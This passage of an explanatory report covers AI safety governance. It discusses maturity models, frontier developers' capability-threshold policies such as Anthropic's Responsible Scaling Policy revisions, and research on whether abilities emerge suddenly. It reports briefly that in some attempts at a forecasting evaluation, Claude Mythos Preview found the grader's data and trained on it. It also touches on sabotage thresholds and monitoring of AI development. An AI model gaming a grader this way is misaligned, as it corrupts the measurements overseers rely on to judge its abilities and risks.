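Naik and colleagues go further by rating each released version of an agent separately, so a new version starts without a rating. They also set minimum requirements for each level, and an agent cannot rise above the second of seven "stripes" until tests in actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviour. When the evidence is incomplete, the result is "undetermined", which is much less likely to give false reassurance than a guess. Of the 30 agents they assessed, 12 received this result.

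But when a maturity model uses minimum requirements, its results depend heavily on where the designers set the thresholds. In the trial, the thresholds, not the scoring weights, determined the agents' levels, and Naik and colleagues have not yet calibrated those thresholds or validated the levels. A threshold that was sensible for one generation of AI models may also be too low for the next.

Legara and colleagues judge whether an institution is ready to use a particular system at a particular scale, rather than giving it a single score. The answer can be no, internal testing only, a limited pilot or wider use. Some gaps rule out deployment, while others only limit its size. Under this approach, the health department would compare its containment procedures with what the new agents can do, which its score of 3.5 leaves out. It would need reliable information about the new model's abilities,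 which it probably could not produce itself.

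## The case for levels tied to what a model can do

The third position on readiness keeps levels, but each level is a set of safeguards, and a model's measured ability determines which set it needs. The developer can measure this ability, usually before anyone else has used the model. If a new model is much stronger than the developer's last one, it needs stronger safeguards as soon as the test results are in, whereas an organisation's stage score would not change.

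### If-then commitments

A developer puts this into practice with if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and they trace parts of the regulation in California, New York and the EU to the same idea.

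Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons show how such a commitment works.

1. Name the threat. Here it is someone with basic scientific training who makes and uses a weapon that could kill a great many people.
2. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must do more. In this case it is a model that could significantly help such a person.
3. Test models against the threshold, often enough to catch one before it gets there.
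4. State the safeguards that a model needs once it crosses. For this threat they include classifiers, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
5. Pause if a safeguard is missing. The developer holds the model back, and if necessary stops developing stronger ones, until the safeguard is ready.

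Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model with the ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and assess the model again to see whether it needed stronger ones.

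OpenAI and Google DeepMind built similar schemes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and adds early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one.

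Levels tied to what a model can do appeal to people worried about sudden jumps because nobody has to predict when an ability will arrive. If it arrives a year early, the obligation takes effect a year early too. This depends on the developer pausing release until the required safeguards are ready. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build a safeguard and its tests give three months' warning. A pause delays the model's release by six months, but without it people would use the model for those six months without adequate protection.

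A commitment can also settle what to do when the tests are unclear. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether its model Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the weapons threshold described above, but it applied the safeguards anyway, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

These policies cover only catastrophes, though, so a booking agent that reads patient records it doesn't need falls far below all of their thresholds. Developers publish many of the test results in a system card when they announce a model. The health department can still learn something from these results, but it would have to work out for itself what they mean for its agents.

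### Early trouble with the tests

Anthropic had trouble with testing from the start. The October 2024 entry in its public record of changes to the policy lists where the company fell short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic concluded that the deadline was leading to rushed tests and extended it to six months for improvements made to a model after its main training, such as better tools.

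A more serious shortfall concerned how far a model was from the threshold. The original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The buffer was meant to let a model grow a good deal between tests without crossing the threshold. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

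That reasoning holds only if capability does not jump. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Grouping capabilities into levels also proved awkward. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may match leading biologists on one task but plan a week of research poorly. Critics of maturity ladders had made much the same complaint about organisations, which also don't improve at everything at the same rate.

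### Why Anthropic dropped the levels and the pause

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for its thresholds and kept the term only for safeguards it already had. It still promised at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For stronger models, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, it now only recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short.

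The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to say what a developer should have to argue, for instance that a model won't make catastrophic harm by small groups significantly more likely.

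Another of the company's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old rules created a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Curtis described the opposite problem in the software industry, where firms wanted a higher level than they had earned, while a developer with safety levels would rather have a lower one. In both cases, the organisation has a stake in its own grade and does much of the grading.

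Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It also promises to delay development in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up research: when it has a clear lead over everyone else, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither covers a close race in which one or two competitors are careless, which was the company's original worry.

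In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also found the old commitment to pause weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

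Their first reaction to the change was still negative. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They came to accept it partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also argued that a company with this view of competition should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly takes the company's later prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

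Both defences of the change are reasonable, but neither addresses a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic might have found a way out of the pause, but it was still the only part of the scheme that accounted for the possibility that safeguards would take longer to build than the model.

### Tests that every new model passes

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite. By then the company had a problem with the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

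For earlier models, Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out this danger. A model that fails them lacks skills it would probably need to speed up research much, so failure is reassuring. The company learns very little when a model passes, because a model can do well on short, clearly defined tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human yardstick |
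|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours' work; 300× = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Score in training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Tests passed by a newly written compiler | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

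Mythos Preview fell short of the benchmark only on the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that a model was below the threshold. The tasks were also getting harder to run properly. In some attempts at the forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's data and trained on it, so Anthropic had to discard those attempts.

The company turned to three other kinds of evidence. The first was the trend in a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models' scores and another to the later ones, then compared them:

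**slope ratio = yearly gain in the later period ÷ yearly gain in the earlier period**

A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had become twice as fast, which is the pace the threshold refers to. The measured ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the later period. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely, so saturation had weakened the index as well as the tasks.

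A faster trend could have causes other than AI, so Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved. It concluded that the gains it could identify came from human work, done without much help from the models of the time. It gave more detail to outside reviewers but not to the public. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity boost roughly ten times as large.

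Anthropic also asked 18 members of staff about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't discuss the question further with them, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

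In April, Anthropic relied most on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer talked to staff, watched them use the model, and concluded that it wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user twice asked the model to check its facts in a tutorial but kept finding errors. The judgement may well have been right, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show others the basis for it, and was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

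An if-then commitment is supposed to replace this kind of judgement with a test agreed in advance. By April 2026, the test for this threshold had stopped working, and assessments relied mostly on judgement.

### From "not applicable" to "met"

Anthropic also kept changing the threshold. Until February 2026 it had two for AI research. A model reached the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 kept only a form of the second, which a model reaches if it can fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The staff survey suggests that the decision on Mythos Preview would have been closer if the entry-level threshold had still applied. Anthropic had moved part of the concern behind that threshold to a separate one for sabotage by AI systems, which it did consider applicable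 to Mythos Preview.

Some readers took "two years into one" to mean doubling each researcher's output. In April, Anthropic clarified that the phrase meant doubling the pace of AI progress. It revised the wording again in July and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That revision, version 3.4, was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of versions.

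Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling in the pace of progress, if three conditions hold:

- The pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
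- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to speed up even more if the trend continues.

The threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, so the company does not have to measure it first. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes most of what followed and compares the versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

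| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | System card for Mythos Preview | Not applicable to this model |
| August | Risk report | Research faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
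| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The August figure was closer to the threshold of 2 than it looked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers both the public report and a longer, private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version also called it plausible that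 the true figure was above 2. Whether the obligations apply depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which no index of AI progress is precise enough to measure.

Acting on expectations has a clear advantage when progress is speeding up. Benchmark scores measure research that is already finished, so a company that waits for them will declare the threshold met some time after crossing it. The November versions of the prospectus acknowledge that Anthropic had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

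The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The November decision is also hard to reconcile with the April estimate that doubling the pace would take a productivity boost ten times as large. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the boost grew enormously in seven months, the estimate was wrong, or AI is speeding up research in some way that the estimate left out.

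Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to do ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. It also plans to test its models' values more systematically, and to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished part of this work, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. As of the November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what else the decision implied.

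### Jumps, weak measurement and competition

Only some of this trouble came from jumps. The clearest example of a jump causing trouble is hacking, for which the policy had no threshold. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing, but Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 removed even that. On the day that version took effect, Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview. The company soon found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts.

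Anthropic responded by giving the model only to selected partners for defensive work, but according to the system card, this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tested widely, saw something alarming and used its discretion. A list of thresholds can cover only the threats its designers thought serious enough to include, and maturity ladders have the same weakness. The August report still left cyber risks out of its main threats, and Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report.

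The tests, however, saturated gradually. Opus 4.5 had already passed most of the tests that Mythos Preview passed, and Anthropic had warned in the system cards for both Opus models that it was getting harder to rule out the entry-level research threshold. Steady progress would have saturated the same tests a few months later. Anthropic lacked harder tests and a measurable definition of the threshold. The definition for novel biological weapons had a similar problem. Read literally, it covered many existing models, since they already gave weapons developers "significant help" with ordinary work. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026.

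Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition. It did so before Mythos Preview was public, and the reason it gave was a race it expected, not a jump in capability. Weak measurement contributed, because a company that can't clearly show it is below a threshold risks an expensive pause over an ambiguous result. Competition also made the November decision harder to check, since Anthropic withheld the evidence on the grounds that rivals could use it. That decision concerned a trend break, which was hard to assess because the available measures lag behind the research.

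In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security side of the report. The gap affected the category of known chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic had a threshold, a safeguard and a firm promise to maintain that safeguard. Better capability tests would not have found the gap, because they measure the model and not its safeguards. Maturity ladders reward practices such as regularly checking that existing controls still work, and developers with capability thresholds need those checks just as much.

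## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

In 2024, Anthropic could not show how far its models were below its capability thresholds, but it was reassured that abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. If that pattern holds, developers can learn a good deal about the next model by testing today's. If it doesn't, a model may pass a threshold between two rounds of testing, and a health department using a staged maturity model cannot know what it will need when it reaches the next stage. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities appear suddenly.

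### What larger models could do that smaller ones could not

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if large models have them and smaller ones lack them. They collected published test results and ordered the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. On many tasks, scores stayed close to what guessing would produce while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above the guessing level.

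| Task | Smallest model that managed it | Parameters | Training compute, first row = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 1 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 13 |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 13 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 22 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 109 |

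Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A later survey with almost the same title, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports 137 abilities in the full list.

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design but was much bigger, later scored well above guessing, so the people who knew GPT-3 best had misread its failure.

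How well some techniques worked also depended on the model's size. Asking a model to give its reasoning before its answer worked better than ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters. But Wei and colleagues did not think any ability required a fixed model size, and they expected better training data to bring some abilities to smaller models.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

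The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models were improving smoothly and that the researchers' scoring made the improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has several steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then:

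**chance that the whole answer is right = p^(number of steps)**

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of all ten right | Chance of all fifty right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

The number of correct steps rises gradually from 8.0 to 9.9. But if only perfect answers count, the model seems to go suddenly from almost always failing the fifty-step task to usually succeeding.

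Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly in GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On the longer answers, the models improved abruptly when the whole answer had to be right, but the same answers showed steady progress when scored by the number of wrong digits. When the researchers added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A short test easily misses this because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all twenty questions on a twenty-question test.

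They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claimed cases came. More than 92% of those cases appeared under just two of its 39 scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. By choosing a strict enough scoring method, they even made image-recognition networks, whose abilities nobody had thought of as emergent, appear to gain abilities suddenly.

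Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size, even while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

### When only the whole answer counts

Even when a model improves smoothly at each step of a task, its success rate on the whole task can rise sharply. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all-or-nothing. Take a booking agent that needs ten correct steps to find a patient, read the referral and reserve the right clinic. At 80% accuracy per step, it fails about nine times out of ten, and no health department would use it. At 99%, it succeeds about nine times out of ten, and staff may be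 tempted to stop checking its work.

AI models become useful to attackers at a lower level of skill, because attackers can keep trying until one attempt works. A criminal whose AI model completes a ten-step break-in 11% of the time has a 68% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. The booking agent would be useless at the same level of skill. An organisation that judges a new model by whether it is good enough for the organisation's own work will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do for an attacker.

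Testers who give credit for individual steps and ask enough questions to detect a 1% success rate will foresee some abilities that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But they need to know what the steps are, and for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out yet, they may have to guess.

### Thresholds that remain under finer scoring

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less.

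Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematics word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. After that the scores climbed gradually. Only the start of the improvement was sudden, and a model just past the threshold was still bad at the exams.

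The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exams by the probability a model gave to the right answer. It also remained when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to make apparent jumps disappear in LaMDA, a family of Google models. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that starts out confidently wrong can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues' models improved in this range before they had learned anything about the answers.

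This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case, but it is less useful to outsiders because a loss of 2.2 on one collection of text is not comparable with the same loss on another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what can be learned about large models from small ones, reports that loss and ability correspond well as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that changes its data for the next model would have to find the thresholds again.

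### Identical models that turn out differently

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate a model's starting values and shuffle its training data. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so a graph of ability against size usually shows one model, trained from one seed, at each size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random seed. On some tasks, the finished models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between.

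| Task | Seeds per setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another, over sequences twice as long as in training | 250 | One-layer models always failed; about a quarter of the two-layer models did |
| Adding numbers with more digits than in training | 200 | Two groups at many sizes, with the successful group growing as models grew |
| MMLU exam questions | 80 | With 10% exam questions in the training data, one group scored near 0% and the other 25% or more |
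| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Most six-layer models scored 100%, some 0% |

In the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain model size, but the share of models that succeeded and the average score had both been rising gradually. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing a model with some skill in one generation, then 30%, 60% and 90% in the next three. A developer that trains one model per generation might well see two failures and then two successes, and would report a breakthrough in the third generation, though with another random seed it could have come in the second.

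The jump is still real for people who have to deal with one particular model, because that model either has the skill or lacks it. The groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the finding counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' account as well as the idea that each ability appears at a fixed model size. One change did come suddenly with size. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared only once models had at least three layers, or two "heads" per layer, and most runs still failed at that point. A developer that trained a single model of that size would probably have concluded that the skill needed a much larger one.

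Training large models 80 times would have cost too much, so for the exam result the researchers took a finished model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further. Guessing earns 25% on these questions, so the models near 0% had mostly failed to learn the answer format. A model three times as large reliably learned the format from the same data. Nobody has published close to 80 full training runs of a frontier model, so how large this effect is in such models is unknown.

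*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds sudden jumps in ability during training. The researchers used Pythia, a set of public models with saved copies from many points in training and ten random seeds for each size. When the models were tested on continuing a repeated string of text, the probability they gave to the right continuation stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, while all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models made it earlier on average.

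The researchers also found a likely cause. A language model has many attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. Just before the skill appeared, several heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to focusing it on the relevant words. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the last saved model that lacked the skill, most of the missing performance appeared immediately. Each head is of little use until several have learned complementary patterns, which would explain why the skill appears suddenly. However, the models were tiny and the skills very simple, and scores on an exam that averages over thousands of such skills could still improve smoothly.

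### Seeing an ability before it arrives

Even if an ability appears suddenly, researchers may be able to predict when it will. Snell and colleagues tried to do this using models that still scored no better than chance. Their method depends on fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples of a single task.

1. Take several saved copies of a small model, none of which can do the task.
2. Fine-tune each on different numbers of examples. With enough examples, some start to succeed, and the more examples they get, the weaker the model that can manage it.
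3. For each number of examples, find the pretraining loss at which success begins.
4. Fit a curve to these points and follow it back to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a future model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve with this equation, in which a, b and c are constants that they estimated from the data:

**loss at which success begins = a × (log of the number of examples)^b + c**

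Researchers used only models with three billion parameters to predict the point at which larger models would begin to succeed on four tests. How far ahead they could predict depended on the test. For MMLU, the method worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

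If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, a factor of 4.3 gives about a year's notice and a factor of 1.9 gives less than six months. A health department that needs nine months to prepare would have enough time only in the first case, and only if someone had thought to test for that ability and the department heard about the result. Prediction is much harder before a model first shows an ability than afterward. Snell and colleagues compare their factors with the factor of a thousand that OpenAI reported for abilities its models already showed.

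Performance can be hard to predict even for abilities that have already appeared. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores relate to pretraining loss and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, modelling benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that well-chosen scores remove some but not all of the irregularity.

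According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, an ability may emerge suddenly even though the mechanism behind it has been developing gradually. Tests on a half-trained model therefore give limited assurance about the finished one, according to the review. Monitoring the mechanism might therefore give a warning that the tests don't.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when tiny two-layer models would learn to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads usually learns to look at the previous word. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, the appearance of this head predicted when the skill would arrive, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. Watching the training loss gave 50 steps of warning. Howe then settled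 the prediction rule before testing it on two new set-ups. The skill arrived within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other.

Howe also tested the rule in an artificial language designed to make it fail, where looking at the previous word was useful for other reasons. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which the skill could not develop. Combining it with early signs in the model's behaviour solved the problem, but only because Howe knew how the skill worked. A developer worried about hacking would first have to find out which internal changes come before hacking.

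### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Developers do this after pretraining, so a model can gain abilities without getting larger.

The clearest jump is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which turned *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about sorting robots, into programming puzzles in a language that no model could have seen before. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for complete solutions did not help, because there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed, which helped for about 100 training steps before progress stalled. When they went back to rewarding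 only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

A tester who stopped at step 400 would have reported that the model couldn't do these puzzles. Giving partial credit would have shown that the model was improving, but not when it would succeed.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between sudden and steady progress to the gaps in difficulty between training problems. If each problem is only slightly harder than the last, a model that has learned one occasionally gets the next one right and can learn from that, so it improves steadily. If there is a large gap, the model goes without useful feedback for a long time and then, with luck, improves suddenly. The paper proves this for a simplified model and reports the same pattern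 in real models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths.

Developers usually train on a broad mixture of problems, so most of their progress should be steady. Jumps seem more likely for skills that have no easier version in the mixture. This is an inference from small experiments, but developers can check for such skills before a training run.

Averages over many problems do look fairly regular. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes them with an S-shaped curve:

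**score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)**

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. Suppose the score starts at 0% and has a ceiling of 100%. With a steepness of 1, increasing compute from half the midpoint to twice the midpoint raises the score from 33% to 67%. With a steepness of 4, the same increase raises it from 6% to 94%. Both curves follow the same law, and anyone who knew the constants could predict either one.

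Forecasters have to estimate the curve's constants from the first, low-compute part of training, but the fit is more stable when that part is excluded. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that fitting the whole curve requires runs long enough to show both the midpoint and the ceiling. It instead uses a simpler local approximation to relate a model's results after reinforcement learning to its size, its pretraining and the extra compute.

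Such predictions work when they extend moderately beyond the data used to fit them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to models of up to 32 billion parameters and correctly predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found predictions for mathematics highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less so for coding and planning, which matter more for an AI agent with access to an organisation's systems.

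### Abrupt, unpredictable, or abrupt in its consequences

People who say that AI abilities emerge suddenly may mean that an ability appears abruptly, that nobody can predict when it will appear, or that its effects on the world are abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished the first two. People working on governance also need to distinguish the third, because one can occur without the others.

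| Case | Does the ability appear abruptly? | Can anyone predict it? | Are the consequences abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-step break-in, with each step improving steadily | No | Yes, if testers score the steps | Yes, if criminals can use the model |
| Continuing a pattern, in Howe's small models | Yes | Yes, from a known precursor | No |
| *Manufactoria* puzzles, in Sun and colleagues' experiment | Yes | Not the date | No |
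| A test whose trend changes with the set-up | Not necessarily | No | Depends on the skill |

There is now strong evidence that single skills can appear abruptly in small models, and some of these jumps remain under finer scoring. Smooth progress is more common on broad exams and in averages over many problems. Abruptness is mainly a problem for developers with capability thresholds, who have to test more often during training. When a half-trained or smaller model clearly fails a test, they have less time than it seems before a model reaches the threshold.

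Predictions of new abilities have improved since 2022, but they work best for skills that somebody has already identified and when they are based on models close in scale to the one being forecast. Forecasting errors matter most to an organisation that schedules its safeguards by date. If it plans to reach level 4 in two years because it expects to need level 4 then, and the ability arrives a year early, its safeguards will not be ready, whether the ability developed suddenly or steadily.

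Consequences can be abrupt even without emergence, because steady progress can also carry a model over a threshold of harm. A developer may watch an ability improve smoothly for months, but its customers get the whole gain on the day of release. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case on Wei and colleagues' list, the health department could still find on Monday that its booking agent can do things it couldn't do on Friday.

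## Whether frontier AI has advanced in jumps since 2024

Experiments on small models show that a single skill can appear abruptly while averages over many skills rise smoothly. It is harder to tell whether the models people use have advanced in jumps, because the strongest ones get nearly full marks on tests that were difficult a year or two earlier, and developers often report results on different tests. All the models have to be put on one scale before any of them can be called six months ahead of the trend.

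### One scale for many tests

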